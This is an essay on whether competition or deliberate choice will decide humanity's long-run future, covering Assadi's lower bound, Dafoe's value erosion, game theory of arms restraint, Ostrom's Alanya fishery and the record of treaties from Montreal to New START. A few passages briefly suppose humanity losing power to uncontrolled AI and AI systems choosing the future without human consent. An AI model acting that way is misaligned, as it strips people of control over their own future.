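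Assadi gives two reasons to think that this freedom may be temporary. The first is that people are currently rich enough to tolerate some inefficiency. An economy that grew by only 1 per cent a year would be more than 10⁴³ times larger after ten thousand years. If there is any limit to the wealth people can get from fixed resources, income per person must eventually stop rising. Population growth could then push people back towards subsistence, leaving them little to spare for their ideals.

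The other reason is that technology now changes too fast for competition to produce a lasting winner. A form of government that suits one level of technology has little time to displace its rivals before the next level arrives, and that level may favor a different form. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive institutions could spread everywhere and stay dominant indefinitely.

The argument about population is the weaker of the two, because birth rates have fallen almost everywhere that people have become rich. A defender could reply that groups who keep having large families will make up a growing share of each generation. But that would take many generations, and much else could happen first.

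Competition could also change what people want. Assadi imagines a future in which digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions. If firms keep copying the most productive minds, the goals of digital minds may gradually shift. Someone might later stop the competition and choose a future, but competition would already have shaped their goals. In an extreme version, which Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Or, as settlers spread through space, those who put all their resources into claiming the next star system might crowd out those who use their resources for anything else. Assadi admits that these scenarios are highly speculative.

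### Three ways to stop the competition

Any of three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future, in Assadi's view.

A world government could ban a practice that gave its users an advantage but led to a future nobody wanted. To keep competition from deciding the long-run future, such a government would have to form, by consent or conquest, and then last. Human political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, but none has ruled the whole world. Even a world government that broke up after a million years would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life.

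Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a ruler. Elinor Ostrom showed that fishers and farmers can manage shared resources this way, and states did something similar when they limited ozone-destroying gases. But even rational parties may fail to agree, because they don't know each other's strength or can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed land 60–40 and avoid the fighting, but the favoured country would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

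Technology might help countries enforce agreements. Two countries could each deposit a large sum that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or they could jointly build robots to enforce it, though each would then have to trust that the other hadn't sabotaged the robots. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly accept fake warheads as real. The winning program would have let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Coordination would also become easier if people came to want similar things, perhaps because better evidence settled some of their disagreements. Assadi thinks both kinds of progress are possible but doesn't count on either.

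A strong advantage for defence would make agreement unnecessary, because people who are safe from conquest can ignore their competitors. Some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies. People with uncompetitive values might compete hard until they were safe, then live as they wished. But they would have to postpone what they cared about for a very long time without ceasing to care about it.

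### The lower bound

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three will be missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Each probability depends on the earlier failures. Someone who expects a world government to fail because states don't trust each other should expect treaties to fail more often for the same reason. The product is only a lower bound because competition could still decide the long-run future even if one of the conditions held, for example if a world government existed but didn't use its power.

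Assadi offers no estimate of his own, and the figures below are illustrative. His formula applies only if humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI, so he multiplies the result by the chance of avoiding both. The last column assumes a 20 per cent chance of such a disaster.

| Chance that each condition fails, given the earlier failures | Lower bound | Lower bound after adjustment |
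|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.64% |

The results range from negligible to likely, depending entirely on the guesses that go in. The formula therefore can't show that an evolutionary future is probable, but it can show what someone has to believe to dismiss the possibility. With equal figures, the bound falls below 1 per cent only if each condition has at least a 78 per cent chance of holding even after the earlier ones have failed. Near-certainty about a single condition would also be enough, but either belief would be hard to justify.

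### Does competition always win without them?

The bound depends on the word "inevitable", but Assadi claims only that it is difficult to see how else humanity could prevent an evolutionary future. Weaker coordination might be enough, since states might need to restrain only a few especially harmful practices. He could answer that any coordination that works counts as strong, but then the chance of achieving it would be much harder to estimate.

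Competition might also lead to a future people want. The formula therefore needs a fourth factor, the chance that competition produces an unwanted future when all three conditions are missing. If that chance is also 0.5, the bound falls from 12.5 to 6.25 per cent.

Dafoe's idea of value erosion is a reason to set the fourth factor high. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts with a race in which AI developers cut corners on safety to go faster. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of such a race, in which more competition can increase the danger. The model is only as convincing as its assumption that firms see enormous value in being first. Dafoe argues more generally that whenever something people value reduces performance in an intense contest, competitors have a reason to sacrifice it. He suggests privacy and relative equality as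 present-day examples. Dafoe (2022) adds that Mark Zuckerberg went to Congress prepared to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

One objection is that countries and companies have competed for centuries while people have become healthier, richer and freer. Dafoe replies that farming didn't obviously make people better off, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made workers more productive and countries that wanted wealth and power needed educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could end these conditions if it replaces workers instead of helping them, and if governments no longer need their citizens' support.

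This is a good reply, but if Dafoe is right about the industrial era, competition has pushed much of the world for two centuries in a direction that many people would have chosen. The fourth factor must then be below 1, though AI may raise it.

### Choice as a growing force

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D expect deliberate choice to prevail in the end. Their November 2024 essay, *The Choice Transition*, describes history as a series of forces. Physics gave rise to life, and biological evolution gave rise to culture, both without foresight. Humans can look ahead, at least a little, as they did when they framed the US constitution, campaigned against slavery and founded the United Nations. Some such projects have largely succeeded, though all had important consequences that nobody expected.

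The essay treats the barriers to steering as matters of degree, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks steering is impossible in principle. But this doesn't show that the barriers are shrinking, and the essay grants that the world's complexity might grow faster than people's ability to manage it.

A further claim is that the change would probably be permanent. If a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition could foresee new forces, cared about the long run and could act coherently, it could stop any force that threatened its position. To illustrate why permanence matters, suppose that the change has a 2 per cent chance of happening each century. If it can't be undone, there is an 87 per cent chance that it will have happened within ten thousand years. If each later century also has a 2 per cent chance of undoing it, choice will prevail only about half the time in the long run.

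Assadi's example of a government that lasts a million years and then breaks up supports the less hopeful case. But he also notes that AI systems needn't age or die, and that their owners might reset them if their goals drifted. Such systems could preserve one generation's decisions for a very long time.

The timing of the transition matters because permanence would be little comfort if competition had already changed what the choosers wanted. AI could hasten the transition by improving forecasts, negotiating agreements, and inspecting secret facilities without leaking what it finds. But it could also make competition fiercer. A company today can serve its owners' and employees' values partly because its rivals can't easily expand to replace it, and because the people who run those rivals have consciences too. *The Choice Transition* warns that AI-run competitors might expand easily and lack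 consciences.

The essay's best guess is that such a transition is very likely at some point for some agent or agents, which could be a small group of people or AI systems acting without human consent. Assadi's standard doesn't specify how many people must do the choosing either. He would count a future as chosen if some group of humans had set the goals of the AIs that ran it. On both accounts, the future could be chosen without most of humanity taking part.

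### Not knowing enough to choose

Even people who can act together may not know what their choices will lead to. Assadi sets this problem aside, but he writes that choosing the future takes a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and he very much doubts that people can acquire it. None of his three conditions supplies that knowledge. A lower bound of 0.8 per cent therefore doesn't mean that humanity has a 99.2 per cent chance of choosing its future.

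If a world council had unanimously approved the petrol engine in 1900, cities would still have sprawled and the climate would still have warmed. This would have happened because hardly anyone on the council would have foreseen either effect, not because of competition.

Some people hope to steer technology by changing the order in which inventions arrive. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) defends this approach against Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and has published an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car instead of decades afterwards. But he told 80,000 Hours that this kind of steering is hard, because it requires finding two workable paths and predicting where each will lead, including all the later technologies that grow out of it. Even spotting the next workable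 step is so hard that anyone who could do it reliably could build a great business on it.

Perhaps people don't need so much foresight if they can notice mistakes and correct them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping humanity's options open, while admitting that there is "an enormous amount we don't know". But this approach works only for mistakes that people can still undo. Many American cities spread out to suit the car, and it is now hard to give them dense, walkable centres. Farming was even harder to reverse. Once it had multiplied the population, foraging could no longer feed everyone, so people could not have gone back even if the whole world had agreed to.

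## The view that states can steer together without a ruler, and the record of their agreements

Unlike Stone Age foragers, governments can bargain with people a thousand miles away, and they deal with the same neighbours and rivals year after year. Many scholars think such bargaining and repeated dealings can give states joint control over some matters, even though no ruler enforces their agreements.

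### Why repetition can make restraint pay

In Axelrod's arms race, each state gets 3 points if both refrain from arming, 1 if both arm, 5 if it alone arms and 0 if it alone refrains. If they play only once, both arm. Suppose instead they play every year, with no known last year. Each promises to refrain until the other arms, and threatens to arm every year after that.

What they do depends on how much they care about later years. Let *w* be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so that if *w* is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 now. A government has a low *w* if it is impatient, or if it doubts that it will still be dealing with the same rival. Its options are worth:

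- Refrain every year: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- Arm now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Refraining is at least as good if *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A state that arms gets 2 more this year than if it had refrained and 2 less in every later year, so it is indifferent if it gives next year half the weight of this one. If *w* is 0.9, refraining is worth 30 and arming 14.

Axelrod's best-known strategy, tit for tat, is a milder threat than permanent punishment. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. A state facing tit for tat could arm one year, show restraint and be punished the next, and repeat, getting 5 and 0 in alternate years. Steady restraint matches or beats this only if *w* is at least two-thirds, so the milder threat requires states to be more patient than permanent punishment does.

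Under this condition restraint can last, but it may not. If each state expects the other to arm every year, arming is still the best reply. Restraint also breaks down if both know which year will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by arming in that year, so neither has a reason to hold back in the year before, and so on back to the start.

All this assumes that each state sees at once what the other has done. If a state can cheat for *n* years before its rival notices, it collects 5 in each of those years, and the condition becomes *w*ⁿ ≥ 0.5:

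| Years before the rival notices | Lowest *w* that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

Monitoring can also produce false alarms. If there is a 5 per cent chance of one each year, a pact with permanent punishment will last only twenty years on average, even if nobody ever cheats.

As in the stag hunt, cooperation is harder to keep up when more states are involved. If a hundred states each have a 1 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If all the others responded by abandoning the pact, it wouldn't survive long. They could instead punish only the cheat, but this would hurt them too, for example through lost trade, so each state would rather leave it to the rest.

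Shifting power can weaken the threat of an arms race or remove it. If one state is growing so fast that it expects an arms race to bring it 2.5 a year instead of 1, its threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If it expects 3 or more, the threat won't hold it back, however patient it is.

States can change some of these numbers. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses ways to lengthen what game theorists call the shadow of the future, such as splitting a large bargain into small steps. If two countries each scrap a thousand missiles in ten yearly batches, either can stop when the other does, and neither gains much by cheating on a single batch.

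### What regimes add

A regime is a set of rules, procedures and institutions through which states cooperate on one issue. After 1945, the United States led the creation of the main regimes for trade and money. Its dominance had shrunk by the 1980s. Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that regimes could outlive the dominance of the country that built them, because they are easier to maintain than to create.

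Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Two governments are in harmony if the policies each would follow anyway happen to suit the other. They cooperate if they start out at odds and adjust their policies until each finds the other's helpful. A treaty between governments already in harmony may be popular and perfectly obeyed without changing either one's policies.

He begins his case for regimes with an argument that they shouldn't be necessary. Soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes at a laundry. The laundry could dry its clothes indoors for $20,000, but the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if no court will help, the laundry could offer the factory $15,000 to stop the soot, and both would come out ahead. The economist Ronald Coase concluded that people can solve such problems by bargaining, no matter who has the legal right. If this held for states, they would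 need no ruler, and any remaining conflicts would be real clashes of interest.

But Coase's conclusion requires clear legal rights, perfect information and bargaining without transaction costs, and none of these exists in world politics. Keohane uses their absence to explain regimes, which he argues governments build to supply some of what is missing.

He doesn't expect regimes to enforce much, because governments guard their independence too closely. Regimes discourage cheating in other ways. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, a country that discriminated against another's goods gave that country a justified reason to retaliate and broke a rule that affected many other bargains. In effect, the rule joins separate disputes into one long game, which is necessary for restraint to serve each country's interests.

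Regimes also make honest deals easier to reach. They give negotiators a place to meet, staff to help them and rules they needn't renegotiate each time, and they let negotiators trade a concession on one issue for one on another. Keohane thinks the information they provide matters most. A buyer may refuse a good used car because the seller knows more about it, and a government may refuse a good treaty for the same reason.

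Most of Keohane's evidence concerns trade, money and oil among rich countries, many of them allies. A government that misjudges its partner on tariffs loses some exports and can retaliate next year, but it may not get another chance after misjudging a rival on missiles. His theory therefore looks strongest in the areas that worry realists least, though if anything governments need reliable information more in arms control.

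### Whether states have to be rivals

Keohane assumes that states are self-interested and asks how they can still cooperate. Hedley Bull and Alexander Wendt focus more on how states see one another.

Bull, an Australian scholar, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society as well as a system. They recognise some common interests, consider themselves bound by common rules, and share institutions such as diplomacy and international law. Even enemies usually protect each other's ambassadors. When militants in Tehran took American diplomats hostage in 1979 with the Iranian government's backing, the Soviet Union voted with the United States in the UN Security Council for their release.

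*Bull's Political Vision* (2017) considers the idea of a society of states Bull's most lasting contribution, and also praises his sense of how far competing interests and values obstruct cooperation. The society he describes mostly helps states coexist by keeping ambassadors safe and borders recognised, which is much less than choosing a future together.

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, goes further and denies that anarchy makes states rivals at all. He accepts Waltz's description of a competitive world but rejects his explanation. A state cannot work out whom to fear from the lack of a ruler or the distribution of weapons. The United States worries more about Soviet missiles than British ones because of what it has learned to expect from past dealings with each country.

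Wendt describes a range of possible anarchies. In a competitive one, each state treats another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic one, each state cares about its own gains and is indifferent to its neighbours'. In a cooperative one, states treat each other's safety as a shared responsibility. He calls self-help an institution, meaning a stable pattern of identities and interests that states maintain by acting on it.

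E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* reports the criticism that Wendt starts his story at first contact and leaves out the ideas about foreigners that each side already has. This doesn't support Waltz, because such ideas aren't part of anarchy either, but it does suggest that rivalry may be hard to unlearn.

Wendt's title can also make states sound more in charge than his argument implies. A language is what its speakers make of it, yet hardly anyone plans how it changes. If rivalry likewise grows out of thousands of encounters, states have causal control over it but not joint control, which requires being able to change the pattern on purpose. France and West Germany did this after 1950, when they put their coal and steel industries under a common authority to make another war between them impractical. American troops were protecting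 both countries at the time, so realists don't find the example decisive.

### The fishers of Alanya

Another way to cooperate without a ruler is to change the rules of the game. In *Reflections on the commons*, the first chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) points out that people who share a pasture or a fishery can often change their situation, unlike the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't because they are in jail.

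Her example is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s they fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a better system. Every September the fishers list everyone with a licence and name all the usable sites, which are far enough apart that one net doesn't block the fish from the next. They draw lots for starting sites. Because the fish migrate in one direction and then return, each fisher moves one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, which gives everyone the same chances at the best spots.

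The rotation also leads the fishers to monitor each other. Whoever has a good site that day will turn up, so a cheat who goes there will meet the person with the most reason to object. The others will back that person because they want the same protection when their turn comes. The fishers settled the few violations at the coffeehouse. Ostrom notes that the economist Mancur Olson, who doubted that large groups will serve their common interests, defined a group's size by how noticeable each member's actions are. By that definition, a hundred fishers at Alanya are a small group.

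When members can't easily watch one another, they can hire someone to do it. In Ostrom's version of the herders' dilemma, two herders earn 10 each if they limit their animals and nothing if they both overgraze. Each would pay an enforcer up to 10 to hold them both to a limit they had chosen themselves.

Kaivanto (2018) argues that a lottery enforces itself only where the sites yield similar catches. If some sites are much better, the community needs further arrangements to stop people poaching them. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025) lists exclusion from later lotteries and occasional threats of violence as penalties at Alanya. It also reports that the cooperative had no legal power over all the fishers. SES Library found no information on how the system has fared since the original studies.

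Ostrom worked out many of her ideas in small, close-knit communities, and Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* treats how well they apply to the oceans as an open question. The fishers at Alanya also work under a state. Turkish law lets cooperatives make local arrangements, and the fishers leave a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the police. Alanya is therefore good evidence that the people involved can write and police their own rules, but weaker evidence that they could do so without a state behind them.

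### Ozone and smallpox

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of states doing something similar on a global scale. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, and that poorer countries would have ten extra years. They tightened the deal in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to end almost all CFC production by 1996.

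Governments report each year how much of the controlled chemicals they make and trade, and a committee deals with those that fall behind, usually by helping them first. The protocol also has two unusually effective incentives. Members may not trade the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. A fund created in 1990 helps poorer countries pay for switching to substitutes.

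Scientists can independently check the results of the Montreal Protocol because the gases it controls accumulate in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Further measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

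The campaign against smallpox had even less machinery. The Soviet Union proposed it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, and the member states agreed the next year. Progress was slow until they funded a larger programme from 1967. The two superpowers supplied much of the vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme. Health workers searched for cases, sometimes offering rewards for reports, and vaccinated the people around each one. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. International commissions then visited countries to confirm that the disease had gone, and the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980.

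The WHO could not punish a country that refused to take part in eradicating smallpox, but it rarely needed to. Countries with the disease wanted to be rid of it, and countries without it were still paying to vaccinate travellers and children. Eradication was more like a stag hunt than an arms race, because countries shared an interest in success but one country's failure could have reinfected the rest. Unlike Rousseau's hunters, though, the participants could help their weakest member by sending staff, vaccine and money. Although governments cooperated, the people they governed did not always consent, and some vaccinators in parts of South Asia used force on villagers who resisted.

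### Nuclear and biological weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency audit members' nuclear material and can report violations to the UN Security Council, where each of those five states has a veto.

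President Kennedy feared in 1963 that the world might have fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were visiting its declared sites. In response, the agency later obtained wider powers from states willing to grant them.

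Much of the enforcement comes from powerful states rather than the treaty's own mechanisms. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to give up nuclear weapons work. In June 2025 Israel, which is not a member of the treaty, and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which was a member. The record is therefore good evidence that states can slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but not that they do so as equals.

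The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is broader and much weaker. It bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that it made smallpox virus by the ton, although the Soviet Union had proposed eradicating the disease. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. The full scale of the programme emerged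 only after one of its scientists defected to Britain in 1989 and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted what had happened.

Seventeen years had passed since the convention took effect. In the arms game, hiding a violation for that long raises the threshold for *w* from 0.5 to 0.96. Negotiators spent the late 1990s on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. Biological weapons are hard to police because they are made with largely the same equipment as vaccines.

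### Nuclear arms control after New START

American and Soviet leaders had more success in limiting each other's missiles. In 1946 they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but from 1972 they settled for limits on their own arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit a series of treaties between the two countries for the decline since the Cold War. The end of the Cold War surely helped too. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

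The last of the treaties, New START, dates from 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to the Kyiv Independent. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged data twice a year. Only the other party could punish a violation, by leaving the treaty and building more weapons, so the treaty was about as close as real states come to the repeated game.

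Verification broke down before the treaty's limits expired. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. The United States formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as RANE's *Implications of the Last Major U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Agreement's Expiration* (2026) recounts. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and in September 2025 it offered to do so for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently did not reply before the deadline.

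New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without agreed limits for the first time in decades (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). The United States called for a "modernized" treaty (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The next day, a senior American official told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported.

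The official meant that China was missing. China refuses to negotiate because it has only a fraction of the warheads that Russia and the United States have, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026). Russia wants Britain and France to join any future deal, and RANE reports that both have declined. China's arsenal is growing quickly, and a state that expects to be stronger in ten years has little reason to accept limits now. The United States worries about facing two rivals whose combined arsenals would exceed its own.

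All three conditions that make restraint difficult in the repeated game had thus appeared: weaker monitoring, an additional player and shifting power. The United States and Russia may still not build more weapons, since both have other reasons to be careful with money and risk. But rebuilding the system would take people as well as political will, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that budget cuts have reduced the American government's capacity to carry out a new agreement.

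### Climate agreements

Governments have tried both binding and voluntary targets on climate change. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. China and India had no targets, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Independent teams reviewed each country's emissions reports. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent of the shortfall. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave. Such a penalty deters little if a country can escape it by withdrawing, and the protocol had no trade rule like Montreal's to discourage withdrawal.

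The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires much less. Each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to set a more ambitious target every five years. Countries that miss their targets face no penalty. Nearly every state joined, but the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Still, the UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from the 3 to 3.5°C projected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. It is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to Paris, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over the same years. Government support helped lower those prices, but much of that support began before Paris.

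### What happens across many treaties

Famous treaties are a poor sample because people remember the great successes and the scandals. Steven Hoffman and colleagues therefore spent ten years gathering every quantitative study they could find on whether treaties work, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies, as he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 had enough detail to be combined statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

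The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result to a common scale showing how far it lies from zero relative to its statistical uncertainty. They compared six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties had consistent effects in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the analysis, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing little will happen if they break them.

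Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial penalties or expulsion were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to have less effect when more countries had negotiated them. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had announced the comparisons of policy fields and enforcement mechanisms before the team saw the data.

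The finding on transparency is awkward for Keohane's view that information is the most important thing regimes provide. But information may help only when someone can act on it. American officials, for example, had strong suspicions about Sverdlovsk but no way to follow them up.

This doesn't show that most treaties are useless. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers don't choose which ones to study at random. The analysis included only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes New START. The scale measures how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. To measure an effect, researchers also need something to compare members with, and when almost every country joins an agreement, as with the Montreal Protocol, few comparable outsiders remain.

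Selection bias is a deeper problem. Suppose 60 governments already plan to ban a pesticide, sign a treaty banning it and then do so. Every member complies, and non-members use far more of it, yet the treaty has achieved nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance is often high because states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would do anyway. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict everyday foreign payments mostly kept their promise. In 2005, Jana von Stein accounted for which governments had chosen to make the promise, and most of its apparent effect disappeared.

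Selection may also make treaties with penalties look more effective than they are, because governments that already intend to comply have little to fear from penalties and may accept them more readily. Selection can hide real effects too. If the countries with the worst problems join to get help, members may look worse than outsiders even when the treaty is working. The statistics therefore support scepticism about treaties that governments can break without consequence, but they can't show what any one agreement achieved.

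### Which cases show joint control

One can try to distinguish joint control from overlapping interests by asking what governments would have done without the agreement and whether a different one would have led to a different result.

The Biological Weapons Convention does badly on the first count. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969 because it thought such weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union had the one large programme that most needed controlling, and continued it despite the convention. Most other members had never wanted the weapons. The convention may have strengthened the feeling that they are shameful, which has some value.

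Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would never have built a bomb anyway. Others, such as Sweden and South Korea, had seriously looked into building one. The treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either, alongside pressure or protection from the United States. The outcome was partly chosen, but mostly by Washington and Moscow.

New START and its predecessors gave Washington and Moscow joint control over the size of their strategic nuclear arsenals, which neither could have achieved alone. Neither would have opened its missile bases to the other's officers without getting similar access in return, and the limits they negotiated shaped what each deployed. This control lasted only while both governments wanted it, and the rest of the world had no say, though it would have suffered in any nuclear war.

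The eradication of smallpox shows that overlapping interests and joint control can go together. Almost every government wanted the disease gone, but their separate efforts had not eliminated it. They had to share vaccine, admit foreign health workers and keep searching in places where few cases remained. It was otherwise an unusually easy case, because nobody gained by keeping the disease and no country had reason to regret doing its part.

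The ozone agreement is the strongest example. Countries' interests partly overlapped. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth it for the United States even if it acted alone, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. But China and India, which could have made enough CFCs to undo much of the benefit, stayed out until richer countries offered to pay. Governments also changed their target several times as the evidence improved, and production changed accordingly. They had joint control in the full sense, but only over one group of chemicals that could be replaced fairly cheaply.

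Climate change is the clearest failure. Governments have agreed since 1992 that they want to prevent dangerous warming, and they understand its causes well. Their policies have lowered emissions below what they would otherwise have been, but each government has mostly gone only as far as its own voters and industries would accept. Together, these decisions will almost certainly lead to more warming than governments agreed to aim for.

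## The view that only a world authority could give humanity control, and the case against one

Some thinkers have concluded that states can't control the future while they stay sovereign, and that people need an authority above states. They have in mind dangers such as a large nuclear war, which might leave nobody to try again, as governments can ten years after missing a climate target.

### Kant's second choice

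The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), compared states to Hobbes's individuals living without a government. He thought reason required both to give up their lawless freedom and accept enforceable laws. For states, this would mean a world republic that eventually included every people on earth. But states didn't want one, so Kant settled for a substitute, a league whose members would renounce war with each other and gradually attract others. The members would stay sovereign, and he admitted that war might break out among them at any time.

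Kant also feared a world state formed by one power absorbing the rest. He thought its laws would lose their force as its territory grew, and that it would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He hoped that peace could rest instead on a balance between vigorously competing states that had too much trade to lose from war.

Friedrich Schlegel, in his *Essay on the Concept of Republicanism* (1796), replied that an international state need not fuse its members into one, and defended a world republic of independent nations. Much of the later argument is about whether there is a stable middle ground between a league that can't enforce its laws and a ruler that nobody can resist.

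### Necessary but out of reach

The atomic bomb made the question urgent. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024) recounts that in the first fifteen years after 1945, almost everyone who thought the bomb required a new world order had a world state in mind, though they imagined very different kinds. James Burnham, an American writer, wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, and then form a world government. A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a democratic world federation. More cautious federalists wanted a world state that would hold all the nuclear weapons and do nothing else.

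Some realists reached a similar conclusion, although their theory led them to expect little chance of acting on it. John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, argued in *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959) that territory used to give a state a hard shell. Invaders had to fight through the frontier and the fortresses behind it, so the state could protect its people, which was a large part of why they obeyed it. Missiles undermined this protection because they could fly over the shell. Herz hoped that people would come to treat survival as an interest of all humanity, but he expected this to take a long time and recommended modest steps to avoid catastrophe in the meantime. By 1968 he had conceded that the territorial state was more durable than he had thought.

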